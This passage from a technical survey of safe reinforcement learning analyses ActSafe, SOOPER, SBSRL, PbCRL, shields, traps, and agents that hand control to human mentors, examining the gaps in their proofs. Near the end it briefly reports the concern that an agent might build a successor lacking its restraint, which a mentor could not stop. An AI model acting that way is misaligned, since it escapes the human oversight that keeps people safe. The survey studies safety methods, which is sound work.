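with $\delta=0.05$. For CSTRL-US, Li and colleagues leave the constant unspecified, so its column shows only $H^4|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|/m^2$, the main term without constants or logarithms.

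| Margin | CSTRL-UC, all episodes safe | CSTRL-US, episodes may be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,600 | 4 million |
| 1 | 18,200 | 16 million |
| 0.5 | 73,000 | 64 million |

Knowing the safe policy helps far more than knowing its cost, because CSTRL-UC only has to measure one policy, while CSTRL-US has to search among all of them. At one episode per second, 16 million episodes take about half a year.

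The bound on violation is pessimistic because it assumes that every episode of the first phase has the worst possible cost. With a single limit, the first-phase learner only minimizes cost, so its regret bound limits its total excess cost over the lowest-cost policy, and therefore the total violation, to about $G\sqrt{t_s}$. For a margin of 1, this reduces the bound from 160 million to 16 million, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

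A designer can't check in advance whether the theorem will apply, because $K$ must be large enough for the first phase to finish, and how large depends on the unknown margin. If the margin is tiny, the learner may spend the whole run in the first phase and never pursue reward. The paper also has no simulations to show how long this phase lasts in practice.

### Why violations can stop here but not under a strict limit

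The constant bound doesn't contradict the earlier argument that, for a learner with low regret under a strict step-wise limit, violation plausibly has to grow like $\sqrt K$ in the worst case. That argument relies on the many trials the learner needs to tell whether action A is 0.005 above the limit or 0.005 below it. Under a limit on expected cost, the learner can mix A with an action B that is 0.2 below the limit. Once it knows that A is at most 0.01 above the limit, it can play A in 95 per cent of episodes without breaking the limit on average. It can therefore keep measuring A's cost without any violation and with little loss of reward.

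The two kinds of result also measure violations differently. If a policy flips a fair coin in each episode to choose between an action with cost 0.2 above the limit and one with cost 0.2 below it, its expected cost equals the limit, so Li and colleagues count no violation. The step-wise total, however, grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

The constant depends on a margin that is fixed before the number of episodes $K$ grows, but a lower bound can use a different problem for each $K$. If the margin shrinks to about $G/\sqrt K$, the first phase takes up all $K$ episodes, and the single-limit bound of $G\sqrt{t_s}$ becomes $G\sqrt K$. For a strict step-wise constraint rewritten as a limit on total cost, the margin is zero, so CSTRL-US has no strictly safe policy to find.

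## Neural-network agents without a known safe set

A grey image of 64 by 64 pixels can take more than $10^{9000}$ different values. A robot that sees through a camera rarely encounters the same state twice, so nobody can list a safe action for each state or draw a graph of safe moves. Pixels also lack known features in which cost is linear. Neural-network researchers therefore replace the listed safe set with a learned model of the world, and evaluate each policy in light of the model's uncertainty.

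They also relax the constraint. Every learning algorithm described below limits the expected total cost of an episode, so the warehouse ramp would pass.

### ActSafe tests policies against every plausible world

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, assume that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $f^*(s,a)$ plus random noise, where the learner doesn't know the function $f^*$. From its data the learner computes a prediction and a margin of error for every state and action. A function that stays within these margins everywhere is a plausible world. With $J(\pi,f)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ in world $f$, and $\mathcal M_n$ for the plausible worlds in episode $n$, the learner looks for policies with

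$$\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}J(\pi,f)\le\xi$$

If the true world is plausible, a policy that passes this test is safe.

ActSafe at first ignores reward and picks the safe policy that leads through the most uncertain states and actions. The new data shrink the margins of error, so more policies qualify as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, it searches for reward among these policies. SafeMDP expands its safe region on a map in much the same way.

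Nobody can search through all plausible worlds when the states are images. The practical version trains several neural networks on the same data and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions disagree. It adds a penalty for disagreement to the cost. Leaving out discounting, a policy may run if

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\Big]\le\xi$$

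where $\sigma_n$ is the disagreement and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the learner is. An invented robot with a limit of 25 and $\lambda=2$ might compare three policies:

| Policy | Predicted cost | Total disagreement | Cost with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near the start | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Drive around the obstacles | 11 | 6 | 23 |
| Cut between the obstacles | 13 | 9 | 31 |

In the first phase, the robot drives around the obstacles because that policy has more disagreement than the other one that passes. If the data from the trip reduce the disagreement about the shortcut to 5, the shortcut's penalized cost falls to 23, and the robot may take it.

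The method relies on the networks' predictions differing wherever data is lacking. If all the networks make the same mistake, the penalty vanishes where the robot needs it. In theory, a large enough $\lambda$ gives a valid upper bound on cost, but As and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a hyperparameter to tune.

### What ActSafe still has to be told

ActSafe's safety theorem assumes the learner starts with at least one policy known to be safe. It also requires Gaussian noise, limits on how sharply the dynamics and the cost can change, and a bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics, which engineers struggle to supply. Under these assumptions, with high probability, every policy ActSafe runs stays within the cost limit. After the first phase, its policy is also nearly as good as the best one it could reach from its initial safe set.

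The number of episodes that the theorem requires for the first phase grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length. For episodes of 1,000 steps, that factor alone is $10^{18}$, whereas the camera experiments ran for about 5,000 episodes in total.

The practical version has no list of seed policies and accepts any policy that passes the worst-case test. As and colleagues state that these policies are a subset of the theoretical safe set. This doesn't follow from their definitions, because the theoretical set admits only policies close to one already in it, and a very different policy could pass the test. A policy that passes is still safe as long as the true world is among the plausible ones.

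But an untrained network makes random predictions, so the test is meaningless at first. As and colleagues therefore give the agent a warm-up of 200,000 steps (200 episodes, or 4 per cent of the training run), in which it collects data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. They compare this warm-up to a period of controlled or supervised operation. In a factory, somebody would have to prevent the accidents during the warm-up or pay for them.

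### ActSafe's simulated tests

All the experiments took place in simulation. Two small ones used a Gaussian process as the model, which is closer to the theory, and the rest used camera images and neural networks. OPAX, one of the comparison methods, explores uncertain states without regard to safety. LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO are earlier algorithms that try to respect a cost limit.

| Task | Compared with | ActSafe's reward | ActSafe's safety |
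|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pendulum, ten episodes, Gaussian process | OPAX, and ActSafe without pessimism | lower than both | no cost during learning, while both others broke the limit |
| Point robot: reach a goal, press a button, push a box | LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag, CPO | slightly below LAMBDA | far fewer violations in all three tasks |
| The same tasks with sparse rewards | an agent that only pursues reward | much higher | one violation, in one task |
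| Doggo robot, two tasks | LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag, CPO | somewhat below LAMBDA, above the other two | stayed safe |
| Humanoid walking between poles | OPAX | competitive | far fewer violations |

The paper shows most returns only as curves. For the point robot, the cost limit was 25 per episode, and As and colleagues checked only the average over 50 episodes.

The pendulum test was stricter. Its cost was the amount by which the rotation speed exceeded 6, and the total cost had to be zero, so a single step above that speed would have violated the constraint. The constraint was therefore effectively step-wise. The theorem doesn't cover this test, because the Gaussian noise in the theorem's model can push the speed past any limit. No policy in that model has an expected cost of zero, so no safe seed exists.

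As and colleagues also replaced ActSafe's solver for the constrained problem. The original solver uses a logarithmic barrier, a term that grows without bound as a policy approaches the cost limit. With an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty during optimization, the agent failed to stay safe even after the warm-up. Safety therefore depended on the optimizer as well as on pessimism, while the theorem assumes that the learner solves its optimization problems exactly.

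In another test, a cart had to swing a pole upright while staying near the middle of its track. ActSafe learned the dynamics well enough within a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute this to the safety limit, which kept ActSafe in a smaller region, where it came across the reward sooner. This advantage depends on the reward lying inside the safe region, as it did here.

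### Shields and safety critics

A designer may prefer to keep an existing learning algorithm unchanged and block its unsafe actions before they reach the machine. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues proposed doing this with a shield, which uses a model of the dynamics that matter for safety and blocks every action that is unsafe under that model. In the warehouse, the shield could run the backward recursion once and remove the ramp, and the robot could then learn freely with the other two actions.

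The robot needs no accidents for this, but the guarantee is only as good as the model. Whoever builds the model has to supply the whole safe graph, and leaving out Ledge would do the same damage as it did under LSVI-NEW. Safety filters, a related family of methods, correct a policy's actions before the machine carries them out. Their drawback, according to As and colleagues, is that the corrections may keep the agent away from useful data, so it can explore arbitrarily badly.

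A safety critic replaces the given model with a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to end in failure. Its target is the quantity

$$F(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is itself a failure}\\ \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,F(s',\pi(s')) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that acts afterwards. In the warehouse, $F$ is 1 on the Ledge, 0.05 for the ramp and 0 for the aisle. The designer picks a threshold, and the agent may take only actions below it. A threshold of 0.1 would permit the ramp, and one of 0.01 would block it.

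The critic can learn the value 0.05 only from trips that ended on the Ledge. Without such trips, it can't distinguish the ramp from the aisle. Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) and Thananjeyan and colleagues (2021) trained such critics. This line of work has produced strong results, including on real robots, according to As and colleagues. Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020) added an upper bound on the probability that an update produces a policy that breaks the constraint.

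### SOOPER learns when to hand over control

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine a cost critic with a fallback, which together act like a shield that the agent learns during training. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious "prior policy" from a simulator or from recorded data. The agent may follow its own policy as long as

$$\underbrace{c_{<t}}_{\text{cost so far}}+\underbrace{Q_n(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{pessimistic cost to come}}<\xi$$

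$Q_n$ estimates the cost of taking the action now and then following the prior policy to the end. When the cost so far plus $Q_n$ reaches the limit, the agent switches to the prior policy. With a limit of 25 and a cost so far of 10, the agent may take an action with $Q_n=12$ but not one with $Q_n=16$.

SOOPER's critic adds a penalty for uncertainty, as ActSafe does, so it rates an area without data as unsafe. An ordinary critic rates an area as safe if its data contains no failures there.

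SOOPER also addresses bad exploration. The agent practises inside its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the prior policy would have to step in, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid handing over control whenever it can do better on its own. A bonus for uncertainty makes it explore and pursue reward at the same time, without ActSafe's separate exploration phase. Wendl and colleagues prove that regret over $N$ episodes grows like $\sqrt N$ times a power of the information gain, whereas ActSafe's guarantee covers reward only at the end of training.

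According to their safety theorem, the expected total cost stays within the limit in every episode, with high probability. The handover rule as stated doesn't seem to be enough to guarantee this when outcomes are random. Suppose the limit is 1 and the agent's first move is equally likely to lead to a state where the prior policy will have a cost of 1.8 or to one where it will have none. The expected cost is 0.9, so the rule allows the move. If the agent reaches the second state, its cost so far is still 0, so the rule allows another move with an expected cost of 0.9. The expected total is then $(1.8+0.9)/2=1.35$, above the limit, even though the critic was exactly right. The rule could close this gap by counting the 0.9 accepted at the first move against the limit, which would leave only 0.1 for later moves. The problem hardly arises when there is little randomness.

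SOOPER kept the limit in the experiments. Wendl and colleagues first trained prior policies in five simulated tasks with altered dynamics, then let the agents continue learning under the true dynamics. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also has a backup policy, and with two standard methods that don't guarantee safety during learning. Only SOOPER stayed safe in all five tasks, and in each task it performed at least as well as every other method that stayed safe. It also learned to swing up a pole from camera images, using an image encoder that Wendl and colleagues had trained beforehand.

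SOOPER was also tested on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller acted 60 times per second, with delays in both steering and position measurements. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. In five runs, SOOPER ended with about twice the prior policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

Five runs is a small sample for a claim about safety. Even if 45 per cent of training runs broke the limit, there would be a 5 per cent chance that all five would stay within it.

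### SBSRL checks a handful of sampled worlds

ActSafe's theory requires planning for the worst plausible world, but its practical version only adds a penalty. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) narrows this gap with an algorithm called SBSRL. It draws $M$ random worlds from a Gaussian process and requires each policy to stay within a slightly tightened limit in all of them. It trims the sampled worlds to fit new data as they arrive. If at least one sampled world is close to the real one, a policy that meets the tightened limit in all of them is safe in reality.

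For this to hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, the theorem requires

$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\varphi(\zeta))}\big)}$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $B$ the bound on the RKHS norm and $\zeta$ the permitted distance from the real world. The term $\varphi(\zeta)$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. With two state variables, $B=2$, $\varphi(\zeta)=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, the learner needs about 66,000 worlds. With seven state variables, as on the race car, it needs almost $5\times10^{15}$. Vignola and colleagues used 30 worlds in their Gaussian process experiments and five with neural networks. They call the bound conservative and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

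SBSRL also explores differently, maximizing reward while requiring each policy to pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding policy is informative enough, the agent follows it. Otherwise, it chooses a more informative one. Exploration ends once no safe policy meets the requirement.

On a simulated pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy faster than versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes only exploring. It also stayed within the safety limit in every episode of the pendulum and cartpole tasks, while a version that used the average prediction exceeded the limit in both tasks. The main experiments drew fresh noise at every step instead of sampling complete models of the environment, a shortcut that the theorem does not cover.

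Vignola and colleagues also tested SBSRL on the kind of race car that Wendl and colleagues had used for SOOPER. They trained the initial model on recorded drives of the real car. Over three runs, SBSRL improved on the initial policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit, while a version that relied on the average estimate had higher costs during training. Cost was the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions, so a light bump against a tyre could be within the limit. Vignola and colleagues state that the neural-network version is a heuristic and that the theorems do not apply to it.

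### Learning the limit from people's choices

All these agents receive a predefined cost signal. Such a signal is easy to define for collisions but hard to define for a car ride that passengers find too rough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) instead learns the cost from annotators, who compare two recorded trajectories, choose the safer one, and also label each as safe or unsafe.

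The usual way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. If $\hat C(\tau)$ is the learned total cost of trajectory $\tau$, the probability that people prefer $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1))}}$$

Training adjusts $\hat C$ to match the recorded choices, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Comparisons and labels rank trajectories but give little information about the size of their costs, which matters because the constraint applies to the average cost. Suppose nine trajectories out of ten are 1 below the true limit, and one is 20 above it because a first collision led to several more. The average is 1.1 above the limit, so the policy is unsafe. A model that places the other nine correctly but puts the bad trajectory only 1 above the limit gets every comparison and label right. Its average is 0.8 below the limit, so it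 accepts the policy.

The new algorithm, PbCRL, adds a "dead zone" of width $\delta$. For unsafe trajectories, training now pushes the learned cost above $\delta$ instead of merely above zero. For a single unsafe trajectory the loss is

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C(\tau)-\delta)}}$$

At $\hat C=1$, the upward push on the cost is 0.27 without a dead zone and 0.98 with $\delta=5$. Li, Ruan and Geng prove that, from the same starting point, the loss with a dead zone always gives unsafe trajectories a higher learned cost than the usual loss does.

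A dead zone can raise the estimated cost too little or too much. In the example, a dead zone that moves the bad trajectory to 5 gives an average of $-0.4$, and the model still accepts the policy. Moving it to 12 gives 0.3, and the model correctly rejects the policy. But if the trajectory's true cost were only 3 above the limit, the policy would be safe on average and the model would be wrong to reject it. The labels are the same in both cases, so the designer has to choose $\delta$ using other knowledge of how bad failures can get. The proof also treats each trajectory's cost separately, but in a neural network, changing one trajectory's cost affects the others.

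Another term in the training loss encourages the model to spread its costs out, because a policy learns little from a cost that is nearly the same everywhere. On standard benchmarks, PbCRL matched the true safety requirements better than earlier methods and produced safer policies with more reward. The paper proves that the algorithm converges, but convergence doesn't make the policies safe during training.

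### Where the unsafe examples come from

All of these substitutes need safety knowledge from some source, but they differ in who provides it and in where a person or system had to fail first.

| Method | Who supplies the safety knowledge | Where the failures happened | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe with images | the designer's cost signal and the warm-up data | in the warm-up, or in a simulator | measured; the theorem covers an idealized version |
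| Shield with a given model | whoever builds the model | none needed | proved, if the model is right |
| Safety critic | records of failures | in a simulator, in logs or in deployment | mostly measured |
| SOOPER | a simulator or recorded data, through the prior policy | in the simulator or the logs | theorem for an idealized version, with the gap described above; measured on a car |
| SBSRL with neural networks | recorded drives | in the logs, if at all | measured on a car; the theorems cover Gaussian processes |
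| PbCRL | people who compare and label trajectories | in the labelled trajectories | convergence proved, safety measured |

To imitate the move from a simulator to a real machine, As and colleagues replaced the warm-up with 300,000 steps in one simulated environment and then changed the robot's motor gear or the floor's damping. ActSafe adapted safely when it used pessimism and the logarithmic barrier, but without them it sometimes broke the limit after the change. Pessimism reduced the reward in some cases.

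Recorded data avoid this mismatch if they come from the same machine, but someone has to collect them. For one simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER's prior policy on two million recorded transitions. SOOPER then stayed safe and outperformed the other methods. Recording that much data on a real robot that takes one action per second would require about 23 days of continuous operation.

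These algorithms also start afresh after every episode. Vignola and colleagues note that this in effect requires manual resets, which are difficult in practice.

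## Mistakes that cannot be undone, and asking for help

Bounds on cumulative violation assume that the learner survives each mistake and starts every episode from the same state. A bound that grows like $\sqrt K$ is of little use if the first violation destroys the robot.

### Traps

A trap is a state from which an agent can never obtain good reward. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) describes it as a state after which the agent's regret must grow in proportion to time, whatever the agent does next. Traps differ from dead-end states. The fenced yard at the bottom of the one-way chute contains no unsafe step, but it is a trap if all the reward lies outside.

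Whether a state is a trap can also depend on whether someone is there to help. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that has pushed an object off a table and can't go on until someone puts it back. The paper's algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, and asks for help if it enters one anyway. In simulated control tasks, it needed less data and fewer interventions than existing methods. But the help comes after the mistake, so it is no use if the mistake has wrecked the robot.

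Kosoy's example of a trap has two actions, $a$ and $b$. The agent starts in a state with a reward of 1 per step. In one environment, $a$ keeps it there and $b$ moves it to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. As with the two buttons, the agent chooses wrongly with a probability of at least one half in one of the two environments. After a wrong first choice, it gets no reward in the $T-1$ later steps, so its expected regret over 10,000 steps in that environment is at least about 5,000. The robot with two buttons could press the other one after its first mistake, but this agent can't leave the state with zero reward.

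According to Kosoy, most regret bounds avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing time into episodes. Some episodic analyses don't require a reset. They compare the agent with the best policy from its current state and treat earlier mistakes as given. An agent in a trap then scores perfectly, because all its actions are equally bad.

### Why curious agents end up in traps

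Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this lenient standard is dangerous. They study "asymptotically optimal" agents, whose expected future reward in every computable environment approaches the best they could still achieve from their current position.

The first part of their proof shows that such an agent must try everything. Suppose it gives up some plan after $n$ attempts. There is another computable environment that looks identical up to that point but gives the maximum reward forever after attempt $n+1$. The agent would have the same experience there, give up at the same moment and miss the reward, so it would not be optimal in that environment. It therefore has to keep trying every computable plan forever, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. As a child, one author wondered whether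 jumping from a great height would let him fly, and because he never tried it, he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

The second part follows from probability. If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time it is tried, the chance of surviving $k$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 500 attempts, this bound is below 1 per cent, and it tends to zero as $k$ grows. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if the means of destruction become permanently inaccessible, which Cohen and colleagues count as incapacitation.

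The theorem assumes that the true environment never lets the agent collect near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring. It also gives no time scale, so destruction might take longer than anyone plans to run the agent. Most importantly, it applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. An agent doesn't need to try everything if it has prior knowledge or gives up on optimality. AIXI, an idealized agent that weighs all computable environments and maximizes its expected reward, may at some point decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

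Their own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee hands over control with a probability that rises with how much it expects to learn from watching. This probability tends to zero, and in the limit Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor.

Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of $-30$ at every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. However, only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it acts on its own, it may still enter a trap because it has generalized badly, and the theorems don't rule this out.

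### Delegating single decisions

Kosoy's agent also checks the actions it takes itself. In each round it either acts or delegates the decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while the agent watches. The advisor must guarantee two things in every state:

- It never takes an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
- It takes an optimal action with probability greater than some fixed $\varepsilon$.

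An advisor who does harmless but mediocre things most of the time is therefore good enough. The agent knows the reward function and a finite list of $N$ possible worlds, each of which specifies how actions change the state and how the advisor behaves. It then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, it draws a world at random according to its current beliefs and looks up the best action there.
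2. It checks every world it still considers possible. If the advisor might take this action in all of them, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after every round, using the new state and any action by the advisor, and discards worlds whose probability has become very small.

If the agent discards its sampled world before the interval ends, it continues with any action that passes the check and delegates when no action does.

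In the two-action example, suppose the advisor always takes the safe action. The agent draws the first world and plans to take $a$. The advisor would never take $a$ in the second world, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes $a$, which rules out the second world. The agent needs no more help after this one delegation, which avoids a loss that no amount of caution could prevent.

But the first guarantee has to be absolute. If the advisor picks the wrong action once in a hundred times, and both worlds on the list describe this correctly, then the advisor might take either action in either world, so both actions pass the check. The agent draws the wrong world with probability one half and then enters the trap without asking. A rule that required the advisor to take an action reasonably often would avoid this failure, but Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover such a rule.

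With $\gamma$ for the discount factor, the agent looks ahead roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Over this horizon, total regret is at most of order

$$(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$$

and, with high probability, the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For a horizon of 10,000 steps these expressions are 1,000 and 10. The omitted factors are large, however. Take ten possible worlds, four actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$, and a value of 9 for the theorem's measure of how costly recoverable mistakes are. Even if the unspecified constant is 1, the bound is better than the trivial one only for horizons above 320 million steps. The method also requires finitely many states.

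### Asking only about unfamiliar inputs

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows infinitely many inputs. At each step $t$ the agent sees an input $x_t$, described by $n$ numbers, and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at this step, given that none has happened yet. The agent never observes this probability, because in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe occurred.

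Because one catastrophe is enough, the payoffs multiply:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has a high average payoff, but its chance of getting through 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000. The goal is therefore for the *total* regret $R_T$, not just the average per step, to tend to zero as runs get longer. The number of questions should also grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient.

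To use an answer more than once, the agent needs a link between inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

If the mentor chose an action for input $x'$, taking the same action for a similar input $x$ is almost as safe as asking again. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should carry over to a similar spot of 3.1 mm. SafeMDP uses a Lipschitz constant in much the same way but requires its value, whereas the agent here doesn't need to know the constant $L$. Without $L$, though, nobody can calculate how safe a run of a given length will be.

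### Similarity alone is not enough

Even with local generalization, any agent that asks about a vanishing share of inputs can do almost as badly as possible. The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, especially in the middle of the section. The safe action varies independently from section to section, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

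Suppose $L=1$, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. The agent never gets an answer for at least 9,000 sections, and it chooses wrongly about half the time in those. A wrong choice has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000 of being fatal, but some 450,000 wrong choices reduce the agent's chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived.

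This problem is so hard because the mentor's policy can switch between actions arbitrarily often. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity in two ways. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs come from distributions that aren't too concentrated. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure based on how many mistakes the adversary can force. The class of policies of the form "operate if the spot is larger than $c$" has VC dimension 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension.

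### The algorithm and its guarantee

The algorithm combines a standard method for learning the mentor's policy with a test for familiarity. At each step:

1. With a small probability, the agent asks the mentor regardless of the input. It reduces the weight of every candidate policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. It picks a candidate policy, usually at random in proportion to the weights, and this policy proposes an action.
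3. It searches its stored answers for a nearby input where the mentor took the *same* action. If there is one within a distance of $\varepsilon^{1/n}$, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the advice and stores the answer.

Suppose the stored answers are "biopsy" for a 3 mm spot and "wait" for a 1 mm spot, and the permitted distance is 0.3 mm:

| New spot | Proposed action | Nearest stored answer with this action | What the agent does |
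|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 mm | biopsy | 0.2 mm away | takes a biopsy |
| 3.2 mm | wait | 2.2 mm away | asks |
| 5 mm | biopsy | 2 mm away | asks |

In the second row, the familiarity test catches a bad proposal even though the agent has seen a very similar situation. A wrong proposal can pass only if the mentor chose that action in a similar situation at an earlier step, and in that case local generalization implies that the mistake is nearly harmless. So the learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the familiarity test limits how much harm each can do.

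With $\varepsilon=T^{-2n/(2n+1)}$, expected regret is at most of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the expected number of questions is at most of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, leaving out logarithms and other factors. For one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, this corresponds to about 100 mistakes with a risk of 0.0001 each, or a total extra risk of about 1 per cent. The agent may ask up to 100,000 questions.

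### Reward without resets

This guarantee has a gap when actions affect later inputs, because it compares the agent with a mentor who faces the same inputs. If the robot has driven itself onto the Ledge, it is compared with a mentor who is also on the Ledge and can't do any better there.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes the gap by letting the mentor and the agent run separately from the same starting state. Regret is the difference in total reward between the two runs, so an agent that enters a trap the mentor avoids keeps falling further behind until the end. The setting has no resets and may have infinitely many states.

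The algorithm is almost the same. Local generalization now also applies to transitions, so copying the mentor's action from a similar state must lead to nearly the same distribution of next states as asking the mentor again. Each mistake then shifts the distribution of the agent's later states only slightly. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a shift of size $\Delta$ can reduce expected reward by at most $\Delta$ per step for the rest of the run. If the sum of the shifts goes to zero as $T$ grows, regret grows more slowly than $T$. This is why the earlier requirement of vanishing total regret, which seems excessive in ordinary learning, is needed here.

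The resulting bounds on both regret and questions are of order

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

again leaving out logarithms and other factors. Plaut and colleagues believe this to be the first such guarantee for infinitely many states with irreversible actions. They also admit that the growth is "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large:

| Numbers describing the state | Share of steps with a question, after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
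|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 4 | 25% | 10 billion |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |

At one step per second, 10 billion steps take more than 300 years. The agent needs so many partly because it learns only from the mentor's answers and ignores the rewards it receives. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting it with recorded data, so that the mentor wouldn't have to cover the whole space.

Learning only from the mentor also limits what the agent can achieve. It is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward even with a mediocre advisor, because the advisor sometimes takes the optimal action.

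### Answers on request instead of a complete list

SLUCB-QVI must be given a safe action for every state before it starts. A mentor provides safe actions one state at a time, and only for states the agent reaches and doesn't recognize. In the earlier example with 100 million states, the agent would never use most of a complete list of safe actions.

The mentor must still be able to answer wherever the agent asks, but this is easier than writing everything down or recognizing every danger. Saunders and colleagues (2018) had a person block catastrophic actions before the agent could carry them out, which works only if the person sees the danger in time. By contrast, Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without knowing that it is dangerous.

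### A 2026 agent with much to lose

Recent theoretical work reduces how much the agent needs to know about similarity. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) modifies AIXI so that it is pessimistic about anything new. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as $-L$ possible, where $L$ is now a large number chosen by the designer. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and much to lose.

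A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to $-1$ or below. If the agent assigns probability $q$ to all future rewards being $-L$, its expected value is at most $1-(L+1)q$. With $L=999$, a probability of 0.2 per cent is enough for a mentor to take over. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that regret against the best of several mentors grows roughly like $T^{2/3}$. Their safety result applies to any event that a program of $b$ bits can recognize. If $L\ge2^{b+C}$ for a certain constant $C$, the agent never causes the event before a mentor has done so. The event could be a disaster that nobody thought to describe in advance, as long as a short description exists. But every ten additional bits require an $L$ about a thousand times as large, and the bound on the number of safety handovers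 grows in proportion to $L$.

The protection doesn't disappear after a single mistake by a mentor. The agent itself can cause the $n$-th occurrence of the event only if

$$n\log_2^2(n+1)>L\cdot2^{-b-C}$$

If the right side is 100, mentors must have caused the event nine times before the agent could cause it a tenth time.

This agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, and the paper contains no experiments. The agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it may never achieve anything its mentors can't. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

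### When help is wrong, missing or late

All these guarantees depend on the quality of the help. In the work of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor need not be perfect, but the agent is only as safe as the mentor. If the mentor has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, it will almost certainly cause one within 10,000 steps, and an agent that does the same has no regret. In their 2024 paper, they suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no reliably safe mentor exists.

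Isolated mentor errors are a separate problem because the agent stores and reuses the mentor's answers. If a tired doctor gives the wrong advice for a 3 mm spot but would give the right advice for a 3.1 mm spot, reusing the first answer for the second spot is much worse than asking again. This violates local generalization unless $L$ is very large. The model also assumes that the mentor always gives the same answer to the same input, but people don't.

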